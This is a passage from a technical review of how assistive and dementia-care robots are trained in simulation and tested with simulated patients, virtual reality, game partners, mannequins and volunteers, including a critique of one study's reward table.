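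This makes the robot's task easier than it would be with a patient, because the same model writes the behaviour and interprets it. If GPT-4o portrays confusion in a stereotyped way, it will also recognise that portrayal as confusion. The robot still made mistakes. At the start of one exercise, the shopper was unsure about the task and asked what to do next, and the robot mistook the question for forgetfulness. Under the published policy, this error would lead the robot to give an instruction instead of a hint.

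Only the authors, who have backgrounds in dementia care, judged whether the conversations were realistic, and they found them reasonable. They acknowledge that they did no formal evaluation, and they planned one with dementia experts, followed by sessions with people who have Alzheimer's disease.

### Hint or instruction: a worked example

Suppose the shopper is confused but has no other difficulty. The confusion continues in 5% of cases after an instruction and in 60% after a hint. Each failed try subtracts about 3 points: 1 for the confusion, 1 for the extra try and 1 for the time.

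If the robot repeats the same kind of help until it works, and each try fails with probability q, the expected number of failures is q/(1−q). That is 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.05 failures for instructions and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for hints. Adding the completion penalty gives the expected cost of each approach:

Instruction: 5 + 3 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 5.2

Hint: 3 + 3 × 0.6/0.4 = 7.5

Giving instructions scores about 2.3 points better than giving hints. Starting with one hint and then switching to instructions carries a penalty of about 6.1, which is also worse than instructing from the start. The robot would choose hints only if the designers had set the penalty for an instruction above about 7.3 instead of 5. Whether the robot's behaviour favours independence therefore depends on a difference of two or three points in the reward table.

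Now suppose that instructions sometimes provoke anger. The transition table rules this out, in the sense that a confused shopper has the same 13% chance of becoming angry after a hint as after an instruction. Let p be the extra chance of anger that comes with each instruction, and suppose that an outburst lasts one step. It costs 7 points: 5 for the anger, 1 for the extra try and 1 for the time. The robot gives 1/0.95 instructions on average, so the two approaches break even when:

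5.2 + 7p/0.95 = 7.5

This gives p ≈ 0.32. If more than about a third of instructions provoke an outburst, the robot should give hints instead.

That threshold assumes that an outburst is brief and that the robot loses only 7 points for it. If the angry person abandons the subtask, the robot misses the 50 points for completing it and loses 10 for skipping it, and the threshold falls to about 4%. An error of this size in a single transition probability is enough to make the robot choose the wrong kind of help. Nobody has measured how often a robot's instructions make people with dementia angry enough to give up.

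The calculation leaves out several parts of the simulator, none of which changes the result in favour of hints. The discount factor penalises delay, which counts against hints. The simulator also limits the number of tries to five, and a shopper given only hints would fail all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Finally, either kind of help can lead to anger or disengagement. If these arise independently of each other, a single instruction completes the subtask with probability 0.95 × 0.87 × 0.78, or 64%, and a single hint with probability 0.40 × 0.87 × 0.78, or 27%.

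### The published policy doesn't fit the table

Yuan and colleagues report that the trained robot gives a hint to a shopper who is only confused, but by their own figures it should give an instruction.

Their policy for a shopper who is only forgetful makes this odder still, because the robot gives an instruction even though hints work better against forgetfulness than against confusion. The penalty for a failed try can't explain both choices. A hint is the better response to confusion only when the penalty is below about 1.4 points, while an instruction is the better response to forgetfulness only when it is above about 3.3.

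Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in people's responses, and present it as a sign that the robot can personalise its help. That explanation doesn't work, because the simulator uses a single transition table for everyone. Bad luck in training is also unlikely, since both versions of the training produced the same pair of choices. The program may have used different figures from the printed ones, or the paper may have mixed up the two states. With c at 3, swapping the states would make both choices correct, though only just for forgetfulness, where the penalty is 5.0 for a hint and 5.2 for an instruction.

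The mistake may be trivial, but a higher average return would not have revealed it. Because there were so few states and every probability was known, the designers could also have calculated the best policy directly and compared it with the learned one. Q-learning becomes necessary when the probabilities are unknown, as they are with a real person.

### Other simulated people with dementia

Yuan and colleagues' shopper doesn't vary from one exercise to the next. In *Learning Robot Policies Using a High-Level Abstraction Persona-Behaviour Simulator*, Andriella, Torras and Alenyà (2019) let a caregiver describe the particular person the robot will help. The caregiver scores the person from 1 to 5 for memory, attention span, physical reactivity and hearing, although the simulator doesn't yet use the hearing score. Doctors and caregivers who specialise in dementia helped choose these features.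 The simulated person can only make a right move, make a wrong move, or do nothing until time runs out.

The task is to sort five tokens into order on a board. The robot can tell the person that it is their turn (level 0), encourage them (level 1), suggest a few possible tokens (level 2), name the right one (level 3) or hand it over (level 4). Its reward is higher when the person succeeds with less help. Andriella and colleagues trained it by Q-learning for 10,000 episodes with each of four invented people:

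| Simulated person | Help the robot gave most often |
|---|---|
| Paul, 85, severe dementia and late-stage Parkinson's disease | Level 3 (35%) and level 4 (almost 35%) |
| Anne, 82, moderate dementia and partial paralysis | Level 2 (40%) and level 3 (20%) |
| Ben, 75, mild dementia | Level 1 (45%) and level 0 (40%) |
| Rachel, 81, no impairment | Level 0 (about 85%) |

The robot gave more help to people with greater impairments, as it should. Only Paul clearly needed fewer attempts with the trained robot than with one that chose its level of help at random. Ben and Rachel did about equally well with either, because the random robot offers one of the three highest levels 60% of the time, which is more help than they need. Counting only mistakes would have hidden the main benefit of training for these two, which is that the trained robot lets them do more on their own.

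Andriella and colleagues also simulated a person whose abilities got worse, stayed the same or improved during training. A robot with fixed learning settings soon settled on particular kinds of help and adapted poorly. A robot that periodically went back to exploring gave more help as the person declined and less as they improved. This is useful for a progressive disease, but a real patient would get some badly chosen help during each new round of exploration.

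The experiments show only that the robot learns to suit whatever person the simulator describes. They don't show whether someone with a memory score of 2 behaves like Paul, though the group considers the simulator validated. The researchers intended the policy as a starting point, to be refined with the actual patient. CARESSER, a later system from the same group, combined a simulator with real patients.

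*Human-Centered AI for Dementia Care* (2024) applies reinforcement learning to reminders for people with early dementia who forget to eat and drink. Its design draws on healthcare theories and caregivers' insights. The researchers compared several learning algorithms in simulation to avoid overwhelming real people with badly timed reminders. They call the results promising and planned to study real users next. The messages are meant to come across as empathetic, and although simulation can help with their timing, only a person can tell whether they feel kind or nagging.

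### Do language models make realistic patients?

Since Yuan and colleagues' study, researchers have begun to test the language models in these simulators. Most ask people to rate how realistic the simulated patient seems.

*An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up project that includes Yuan. A newer OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, plays a person with Alzheimer's disease who needs help with an everyday task such as taking medicine. The model generates each reaction itself, without a transition table, based on the stage of the disease, the care setting, the current step of the task and the recent conversation. Fourteen people with relevant expertise played the caregiver and rated 112 of its replies. The average rating was between about 3.5 and 4 out of 5, although half of the raters reported no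 role in dementia care.

The raters' comments on 20 replies, mostly the weaker ones, are more informative than the average. In nine cases the simulated person did something implausible for the task, such as planning several steps ahead at a stage when most people can't. In four, the behaviour didn't suit the setting. For example, residents in assisted living don't usually keep their own medicines. In five, the person was too compliant. This is probably the most serious fault for training, because a robot that practises with overly agreeable people will learn that almost any prompt works.

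*DemMA* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower ratings for ordinary language models. Clinical experts gave a model about 1.8 out of 5 when it was simply asked to play a person with dementia, and adding a detailed clinical profile raised this only to about 2.2. Song, Wu and colleagues describe one fault as "over-perfect" speech, in which the model drifts back to an assistant's fluent, polite style during a long conversation. They therefore trained a model on 2,709 artificial conversations covering nine subtypes of dementia, with labels for sounds and for gestures such as pushing a caregiver away. Experts, medical students and AI judges all preferred it to the simpler versions. But other language models wrote the conversations and experts checked them, so no real patient's speech went into the training.

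The two studies used different models, instructions and criteria, so their ratings aren't directly comparable. Still, a range from under 2 to nearly 4 suggests that a realism score means little without a fixed point of reference.

Medical schools can compare a simulated patient with the people they hire to act as patients. In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (2024), twenty medical students interviewed both a language-model patient and trained volunteers by text, without knowing which was which. The model did as well as the volunteers or better on most measures. This is good evidence that it can be useful for teaching, but the volunteers weren't ill, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model behaves like a real patient. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) also uses actors for comparison, because privacy rules make real patients' conversations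 hard to obtain.

*The Average Patient* (2026) instead compares language models' answers to standard questionnaires with those of real people who had the same total score. It covers depression, anxiety and other psychiatric conditions, but not dementia. The seventeen models were told only how severe their simulated condition was. On the depression questionnaire, they reported all eight of the symptoms examined at least 99% of the time, while about half of comparable real people did. Across the questionnaires, real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models'.

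A simulated patient of this kind has a little of every symptom, whereas real patients differ in their symptoms. One can't sleep, for example, and another feels worthless. The models also exaggerated how depressed they were. Those told that they were mildly depressed had a median score of 12, although the mild range ends at 9.

The same paper compares the models with uninjured students in an earlier experiment who faked the after-effects of an injury for money. These students denied having symptoms 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total score, while no model exceeded 0.37. People seem to know that a patient doesn't have every symptom. Only 39 students were faking, so this is limited support for using actors as stand-ins for patients, but it suggests they are better ones than a language model given a one-line description.

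Simple remedies helped little. Adding a reminder that people differ raised the variation from 16% to 29% of the real amount, and no combination of model and settings exceeded 57%. Giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms to act out worked best. In interviews, this restored between half and two thirds of the variation. For a dementia robot, the equivalent would be records of how particular people reacted to particular prompts, but such records are scarce.

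### What happens when real people replace simulated users

Researchers have to test the same system with both simulated and real people to find out whether unrealistic simulated people distort its results. The largest studies of this kind involve software assistants, not robots.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people acting as customers of an airline or a shop with 31 language-model simulators on the same 165 tasks. The customer-service software succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the best of them. The simulated customers gave all the necessary details at once and rarely complained. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49% were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

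More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. In a small test, telling a model how real customers behave made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The software did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task.

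The error varies with who is being simulated. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carried out similar shopping tasks. Simulators were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the tested software's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulation also made moderately difficult tasks look easier than they were, and hard tasks look harder. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount.

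*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real and simulated users in coding and writing tasks, based on 24 simulators. The simulators left out some things that real users do and added things that real users don't do. Pairing simulators with complementary behaviors narrowed the gap somewhat.

The health study with the most participants, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), shows that simulation can be badly misleading. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Some could consult a language model, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario directly. People who consulted the same models named one less than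 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the people without them. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the results were better and less varied, and correlated only weakly with the results from real people.

All these participants were members of the public acting out a role. None of the studies compares a simulated person with dementia to recordings of real people with dementia doing the same task. A model that makes airline customers too cooperative and too clear is probably also inaccurate when it simulates someone who has forgotten what the shopping list is for.

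### What simulated patients are good for

In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) tested a method very close to filling in a transition table by guesswork. They used four earlier studies of apps that help people stop smoking or improve their well-being. Three of the studies had produced between 1,710 and 2,366 real observations each. Five language models predicted how a user in a given state would respond to a given message. The researchers trained policies on these predictions, then tested the policies in simulations built from the real data.

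The resulting policies could do better than simple baselines, so invented data were more useful than none. The models' predictions were about as good as those of human raters who did the same task, but real data were better than either. This is the most direct evidence on designs like Yuan and colleagues', and it is moderately encouraging about a first version of a policy. It also suggests that replacing a language model's guesses with people's may not improve the table much, although clinicians who know the patients might do better than Albers and colleagues' raters. Rewording the model's instructions made a considerable difference, so anyone who uses this method should try several versions. Including a few real examples generally helped.

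A reasonable starting policy is useful for patients. Andriella and colleagues argue that a robot with no prior training could distress someone with dementia and make them permanently unwilling to use robots. If the robot's starting policy already gives Paul more help than Rachel, the remaining training can be shorter.

Simulation also lets developers find faults, such as the question Yuan and colleagues' robot misread, without troubling a patient, and run the same exchange again after each correction. The simulated person doesn't have to be lifelike for this purpose. Pan, Liu and colleagues, in *A Database of Multimodal Data to Construct a Simulated Dialogue Partner*, are building a partner for a picture-describing task from transcripts of 12 people with Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older adults. They argue that the partner's replies needn't be realistic as long as they cover the range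 of things people might do, and cite earlier work in which choosing at random within such a range led to better results. A robot that has met every kind of reply in training is less likely to get stuck when a patient gives one. This argument applies to training, but a simulator used to predict how often a robot will succeed must also produce each kind of reply about as often as patients do.

The transition table's assumptions are easy to inspect, which is an advantage over newer simulators that leave everything to a language model. A nurse who looks at Yuan and colleagues' table can object that instructions do make some people angry, and a programmer can change that figure and retrain the robot the same day. In Gangaraju and colleagues' simulator, the chance of an angry reply depends on the model and the wording of its prompt, and nobody has written it down. Few researchers estimate it, though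 they could do so by running the same scene many times.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. A useful first test for the shopping robot would be to have it give confused people hints and instructions, and count how often each clears the confusion and how often each makes them angry.

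## Real people in virtual worlds

In a virtual-reality test, the robot and the room exist only in software, but a real person moves the body that the robot tries to help. The participant wears a headset, sees through the simulated person's eyes, and controls that person's head and arms by moving their own. The robot has to cope with real human behaviour, but nobody is injured if it swings its arm at the participant's face.

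*Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) added a headset and two hand-held controllers to the Assistive Gym simulator. The headset's height above the floor sets the height of the virtual body. The software copies the angle of the head, calculates how the waist must bend to put the head in the right place, and finds arm positions that put the virtual hands where the real ones are. Each virtual arm has seven joint angles, but a controller's position and orientation supply only six numbers, so the software has to estimate where the elbow is, sometimes wrongly. Erickson and colleagues found these errors minor. They probably matter more for a robot that washes an arm than for one that brings a spoon to the mouth.

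### Eight participants and two robots

The study used eight policies, slightly modified from those published with Assistive Gym. Each policy covered one combination of four tasks (feeding, drinking, itch scratching and bed bathing) and two robots. The PR2 is a wheeled robot with two arms, and the Jaco is a single arm fixed in place. All eight policies had trained with a simulated person who held one pose throughout each attempt.

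These policies did badly in pilot sessions with lab members, so Erickson and colleagues retrained all eight on a more varied simulated body. They then compared the original and revised versions in a formal study. The eight participants, four women and four men aged 19 to 24, were able-bodied and had no cognitive or visual impairments. Each did 16 trials of 20 seconds, one for each combination of task, robot and version, while sitting in a wheelchair or lying on a hospital bed. They knew the task but had no instructions on how to interact with the robot.

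To succeed, a robot had to get at least 75% of the food or water into the mouth, make 25 scratching movements near the itch, or wipe 30% of the markers off the arm. The simulation columns give the original policies' success rates over 100 simulated trials:

| Task | PR2, simulation | PR2 original, people | PR2 revised, people | Jaco, simulation | Jaco original, people | Jaco revised, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
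| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Itch scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bed bathing | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 55% | 46% | 16% | 37% |

Both robots' original policies averaged 46% in simulation. With real people, the Jaco's average fell to 16%, while the PR2's rose slightly to 50%. Testing only the PR2 could have suggested that the policies transferred well, although it did worse at scratching and failed every bathing trial. In one bathing trial, it moved away from the person. In a scratching trial, the Jaco went behind the wheelchair instead of scratching the person's arm. Erickson and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the robots to their positions, because the software chose a good place for the PR2 to stand, whereas the Jaco had a fixed mounting.

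Retraining raised the averages to 55% for the PR2 and 37% for the Jaco. Most of the gain came from scratching and from the Jaco's drinking task. The PR2's success rates at feeding and drinking didn't change, and the Jaco's fell from 63% to 45% at feeding, though its average reward hardly changed. Neither robot succeeded in any bathing trial, but the bathing rewards improved from −87 to −18 for the PR2 and from −126 to −16 for the Jaco, so the robots probably got closer to the arm without wiping enough of it.

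With eight trials per figure, one extra success adds 12.5 percentage points, so the Jaco's decline at feeding may be due to chance. Figures such as 45% and 42% can't come from eight pass-or-fail trials, and the paper doesn't explain them. Participants also practised with a revised policy before each task, which may have favoured the revised policies. But practice probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, because the original policies often failed even to approach the person.

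### A fault the simulator couldn't reveal

The original policies were trained on one male and one female body, each with a fixed height and a waist that never bent. Real people lean and slouch, and the participants' torsos ranged from 51 to 58 centimetres. A policy locates the person from the position of the head, or of the shoulder, elbow and wrist. A shorter torso or a bent waist can give the neural network a combination of inputs that never came up in training, which makes its output unpredictable.

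The remedy was a small amount of domain randomisation. Before each training attempt, the simulator now picked a random torso height, between 50 and 70 centimetres for men or 44 and 64 for women, and turned each of the three waist joints by a random angle of up to 10 degrees in either direction. The rest of the training stayed the same.

In simulation, the revised policies earned about the same rewards and success rates as the original ones, so those scores gave no reason to prefer the revised policies or to suspect that torso height mattered. When a policy is trained and tested on the same torso height, being unable to handle other heights doesn't lower its score. More trials of this kind would have made the scores more precise, but would not have shown how the policies performed at other heights.

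The pilot sessions showed which omissions to fix first. A designer could have thought of torso height without a headset, but could equally have thought of dozens of other omissions. However, Erickson and colleagues changed height and waist bending together, so the success rates don't show how much each contributed. The participants' torso heights differed clearly from the original simulated ones (p < 0.001) but not significantly from the revised ones (p = 0.29), though a test with only eight people can easily miss a real mismatch. All eight torsos also fell in the lower half of the new male range, so the study didn't test how the robots would treat someone much taller.

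Average reward can hide such faults in other settings too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott and Carroll (2021) wrote a set of small tests that each check whether a policy behaves sensibly in one awkward situation. They used the tests to judge three proposals for making policies more robust, and found effects that average reward generally hadn't revealed. The policies played a cooking game that researchers have used since 2019 to study how well software trained with simulated partners works with people.

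### Cooking with human partners

The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a plate, which earns both of them 20 points. People play in a web browser, without a headset, and the task does not involve care. But the game isolates the choice of what kind of partner to train a policy with, which designers of care simulators also face.

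*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes policies trained in three ways. Some trained with copies of themselves (self-play), some in a small group of similar policies, and some with a model of human play, a neural network that had learned to copy people's moves. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to build this model and the other half to build a second simulated human for testing.

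They expected self-play to fail at cooperation because a partner's mistake hurts both players, whereas in competition an opponent's mistake helps a policy that plans for perfect play. In one of their examples, a policy that assumes a perfect partner chooses a plan worth 8 points but gets 1 when the partner does something else.

Sixty people then played, each with one kind of policy. The policies trained with the human model scored higher than the other two kinds in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The overall difference was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), but smaller than in the tests with the simulated human. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned how the self-play policies behaved and adapted to them, which the simulated human couldn't do. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, those policies usually kept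 going round in one direction and collided with people until the people gave way. A dressing robot that relied on its patient to give way could injure a patient who is unable to move.

The analysis left out 41 of roughly 300 games. Some were incomplete, and in many others the person made no effort to cook and mainly watched the computer's cook or got in its way. With these games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). A care robot will meet people who get in its way, so the weaker result may be more relevant here.

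These experiments are a further reason to distrust Assistive Gym's high success rates when the simulated person had trained alongside the robot. The headset study doesn't settle whether those rates can be trusted, because its policies had trained with a person who held still.

Later work confirmed that self-play does badly with people, but found a remedy that doesn't need human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play policies and saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new policy with all of these as partners. In games with 114 people, it delivered more soup than policies trained by self-play or with a human model (p < 0.001 for both). The comparison may overstate its advantage, because the human model was built from fewer recordings than in the earlier study, with only five games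 per kitchen to divide between training and testing.

The less skilled partners were essential. When Strouse and colleagues left untrained and half-trained partners out of the training, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. Deliveries with a partner who moved more or less at random fell from 8.6 to 1.0. This supports Pan and colleagues' argument that practice partners should cover the range of what people do, even if they aren't realistic.

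Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that most failures in the original game come from unfamiliar situations. They paired policies from separate training runs, so all the partners were software. In the ring-shaped kitchen, a policy scored 214 on average with a copy of itself and 96 with a policy from another run. Gessler and colleagues then started training games from situations that had arisen between mismatched pairs. Each policy still trained only with itself, but its average score with policies from other runs rose to 198. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own results and thought it unlikely. The explanation also fits the headset study, where participants' bodies put the robots in situations that had not occurred in training.

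Training can vary the surroundings as well as the partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They also trained their policy to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner's actions to some extent. With 73 people in two kitchens, it scored higher than five rival methods, though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the rivals had trained in both. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. A care robot likewise has a new partner and new surroundings whenever it goes to a new patient's home.

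Progress on games between software partners has been even faster. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote game-playing programs and improved them through trial runs. On one kitchen in Gessler and colleagues' harder version of *Overcooked*, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 218 with partners from separate runs of the same model, while the best older method in the comparison scored 23. However, no people played in the *Overcooked* tests, and Chirra and colleagues describe success with such partners as necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers.

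In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), policies generally scored lower with 40 human players than with other policies, which the paper attributes to the players' varied experience of the game. Simulated humans don't capture this variety well. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded human games with games by models that had learned from people, and found that the models didn't cover the full range of ways people divided the work. Ranking policies by how well they play with such models can therefore miss differences that would show up with real players.

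### What a headset leaves out

A headset adds real movement to a test but no physical contact. Participants in the Assistive VR Gym study could see a washcloth reach their arm but couldn't feel it. The robot also couldn't push the arm aside, because the virtual hand followed the real one. The physics engine still calculated contact forces and subtracted points for high ones. But participants couldn't flinch or complain of pain from forces they didn't feel, so the study provides no evidence about pain.

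The headset study also provides little evidence about fear. One questionnaire item was "I felt I would be safe if this were a real robot." Participants agreed with it more for the revised policies than for the original ones, which is useful for comparing the two. But they were imagining the real robot, and they knew the virtual one couldn't hit them. Some of them might lean away from a real metal arm approaching their mouth with a spoon, and the robot would then have to respond to movements absent from the headset study.

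Only able-bodied people could take part in the study. The equipment excludes many of the people who most need help with eating or washing, because they can't hold the controllers that move the virtual arms. Erickson and colleagues also note that their policies assume a cooperative person. They didn't test either set of policies on a real robot, so their success rates can't show how well performance in virtual reality predicts performance outside it.

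### Measuring a strap instead of guessing

Contact forces in a simulator depend on how much straps, cushions and skin give under load, which designers often estimate by eye. In *Beyond Heuristics*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much a real strap gives. The strap goes around a walking person's pelvis and connects them to a robot that follows behind and steadies them if they lose their balance.

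Their simulator treats the strap as a set of springs and dampers:

F = Kq + Dq̇

Here q is how far the strap has moved or turned relative to the pelvis, and q̇ is how fast it is moving or turning. K is the stiffness, which resists displacement, and D is the damping, which resists speed. The strap can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. Each of these six motions needs a stiffness and a damping value, so there are 12 values.

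Six healthy people aged 21 to 40 took part, five for the measurements and one for the final test. The five wore the strap at eight to ten levels of tightness and twisted, leaned and reached while cameras tracked them. Each then chose the level that felt safe and comfortable. A search program adjusted the 12 numbers until the simulated strap moved as much like the real one as possible.

Yang and colleagues conclude that seven of the numbers can be the same for everyone and that five need adjusting for each user. Seven may be too many, because their method counts a number as shared when it varies little between people compared with how much it varies between repeated fits for the same person. A badly measured number can therefore qualify. They count vertical stiffness as shared, although its estimated range is 377 to 39,400 newtons per metre.

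For the sixth person, the simulator used the group's average for all 12 numbers, so the individual adjustment remains untested. The averages worked fairly well. As the person walked, the strap's sideways position relative to the pelvis typically varied by 9.8 millimetres in reality and 8.4 in simulation. A very soft simulated strap gave 22.1 millimetres and a very stiff one gave 1.0. But those two settings were deliberately extreme, and the study didn't compare the measured values with an experienced engineer's guess.

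The simulated walker's joints matched the real ones less consistently. Walking with the robot reduced the knee's range of motion by 5.4 degrees both in reality and in simulation. The hip's range fell by 6.4 degrees in reality and 5.5 in simulation, but this is weak evidence for the measured strap, because simulations with very soft and very stiff straps came almost as close to the real range. The ankle's range grew by 2.7 degrees in reality but shrank by 0.8 in simulation.

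The cameras recorded movement but not force, so a simulated strap could move correctly and still pull too hard or too gently on the hips. Yang and colleagues leave measuring force and studying people with impairments to future work. Someone who sags into the strap after a stroke would load it quite differently from a healthy volunteer reaching for a cone.

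## Tests on mannequins and a single volunteer

Researchers need something solid to test how a sleeve snags or how a body sags when a robot lifts it, because a headset can't show either. They usually begin with a stand-in that feels no pain, such as a medical mannequin or a second robot, and some then try the robot on one healthy volunteer.

### One robot dresses another

Clegg and colleagues had a PR2 pull the sleeve of a real hospital gown onto the arm of a Meka, another humanoid robot. The Meka tried to hold its arm in place while making random movements that imitated dyskinesia. With the arm straight, the PR2 succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. With the elbow bent at 45 degrees, a separately trained policy succeeded in all 20. The force at the PR2's gripper averaged about 1 newton and never rose above 8.35 newtons. However, a sensor there measures the robot's pull, not how the cloth presses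 on each part of the arm.

The policies had no further training on the real robots, but Clegg and colleagues used a little real data to tune the simulator. Someone first steered the PR2 by hand through dressing the Meka. A search program then adjusted the stiffness, damping and friction of the simulated cloth until it produced forces similar to those in the real run. This fitted the simulator to this gown and this arm, and the trials don't show how well the policies would work with a different gown.

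They also slowed the robot down. The policy chose an action 10 times a second instead of 100 and had 20 seconds for each attempt instead of 6. The PR2 carried out 40% of each commanded movement, a change that had lowered the success rate only from 100% to 97% in an earlier simulation test.

Because the care recipient was a robot, Clegg and colleagues left out the proximity sensor, which is meant for human bodies, and added reward terms for keeping the gripper close to the arm and in line with it. In simulation, removing the sensor had lowered success with weak-armed people from 99% to 79%, so the hardware trials didn't test a sensor that a policy for real people may well need. Researchers have also tested dressing robots on people, whose arms vary far more than the Meka's.

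### Learning to lift a person without throwing them

Lifting a whole body is harder, because the robot has to carry the weight and keep its own balance. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, trained a wheeled humanoid called AIREC to move someone from a bed into a wheelchair. AIREC can move in 35 separate ways, from its base to its fingers. Takenaka, in *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population*, reports that it is a 150-kilogram prototype and that the professor leading its development doesn't expect it to be ready for care facilities until around 2030.

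The simulated person is made of spheres and cylinders, has 15 joints and stands 155 centimetres tall, with a random mass between 11 and 33 kilograms. With 2,048 copies of the scene running on one consumer graphics card, the simulated robot learned to lift competently in under an hour.

Miller and colleagues first tried a fairly standard reward, which rose as the robot's hands got closer to the person and the person got closer to the wheelchair. They used it to train five policies for a version of the task with an obstacle in the path. One carried the person upside down by the ankles, two threw the person overhead and behind the robot, and one flipped the person through a full circle. Only the fifth succeeded. The reward depended on where the person ended up, so throwing the person could earn as much as carrying them.

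Three additions prevented this. The first, Sparse Interaction Edges, pairs points on the robot with points on the person. For example, the hands are paired with the left shoulder and left thigh, and the arms with the right shoulder and right thigh. The policy receives the distance d between the points in each pair, and the reward includes the average of 1 − tanh(d/k), which approaches 1 as the points meet. The constant k sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. In a simpler task with a large ball, the robot had pushed the ball with one hand, but with this addition it hugged and lifted the ball, then threw it.

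Interaction Gated Transport deals with the throwing. It multiplies the reward for moving the person by a gate:

σ = 1 / (1 + e^((d − 0.3)/k))

Here d is the longest distance, in metres, among the pairs that involve the hands and forearms, and k now sets how sharply the gate closes. The gate is close to 1 while the robot holds the person against its arms, one half at 30 centimetres, and close to 0 beyond that. The robot therefore gets almost no reward when the person is flying towards the wheelchair.

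The remaining addition, the Hinted Object Path, is a route for the body that the designers drew by hand, with 100 waypoints leading up from the bed and down into the seat. A reward based only on the distance to the goal favours the straight line, even when something is in the way. The robot got stuck this way with the ball, pressing it against the side of the box it was meant to go into. The route only needs to be approximate. The robot followed it closely early in training and later departed from it.

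With all three additions, every training run produced much the same lift, but they did not fix another loophole. The robot was originally rewarded for accurate placement at every time step, so it rushed to the wheelchair to collect the reward for longer and placed the person less accurately. Miller and colleagues changed the reward to count only improvements in accuracy. If u is the accuracy score, the rewards u₁ − u₀, u₂ − u₁ and so on add up to the final score minus the initial one, so arriving early no longer brings any extra reward.

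None of the reward terms penalises force on the person. Miller and colleagues chose the paired points to make the lift more comfortable, relying on their own judgement of comfort.

They also varied the simulated person. Policies trained with a range of body masses, or with heights from 115 to 180 centimetres, completed the transfer in most cases. When random forces of 300 to 500 newtons hit the person's chest during training, the robot learned to wrap a hand over the shoulder and hold the person closer. This adaptation is useful, but a push on the chest is a crude model of a spasm, in which the person's own muscles move the limbs.

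### From the simulator to the mannequin

Miller and colleagues recorded the policy's motion in simulation and played it back open-loop on AIREC, rather than running the policy on the real robot. They did this in a replica bedroom with a hospital bed and a standard wheelchair. The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall, had realistic joints and wore jeans and a jumper. The team loosely wrapped its wrists and knees together to make it behave more like the simulated body. The mannequin weighed 15 kilograms, whereas the healthy range for an adult of that height starts at about 44.

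Without help, AIREC lifted the mannequin, turned, set it down in the wheelchair and withdrew. It did this with the wheelchair in two positions. Miller and colleagues believe that no humanoid had done this before. Between 2006 and 2015, several Japanese robots moved actual people from bed to chair, but a caregiver did part of the work, such as lifting the legs.

The replay worked only after changes to the simulator and to the speed of the motion. To begin with, the simulated motors behaved differently from the real ones. In simulation, each joint produced a torque of

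τ = Kp(θ_cmd − θ) − Kd θ̇

The simulated controller pulls the joint angle θ towards the commanded angle θ_cmd like a spring and resists fast movement. The real robot uses a different controller, and the team didn't know its exact equation. The mismatch grew with speed, so they replayed the motion at a third of the original speed, at which a ten-second lift would take thirty seconds. The joint angles then followed the commands with a small lag, but the torques still differed substantially. This gap is serious for a patient because torque determines how hard the arms squeeze. A slower lift also gives the body more time to slip.

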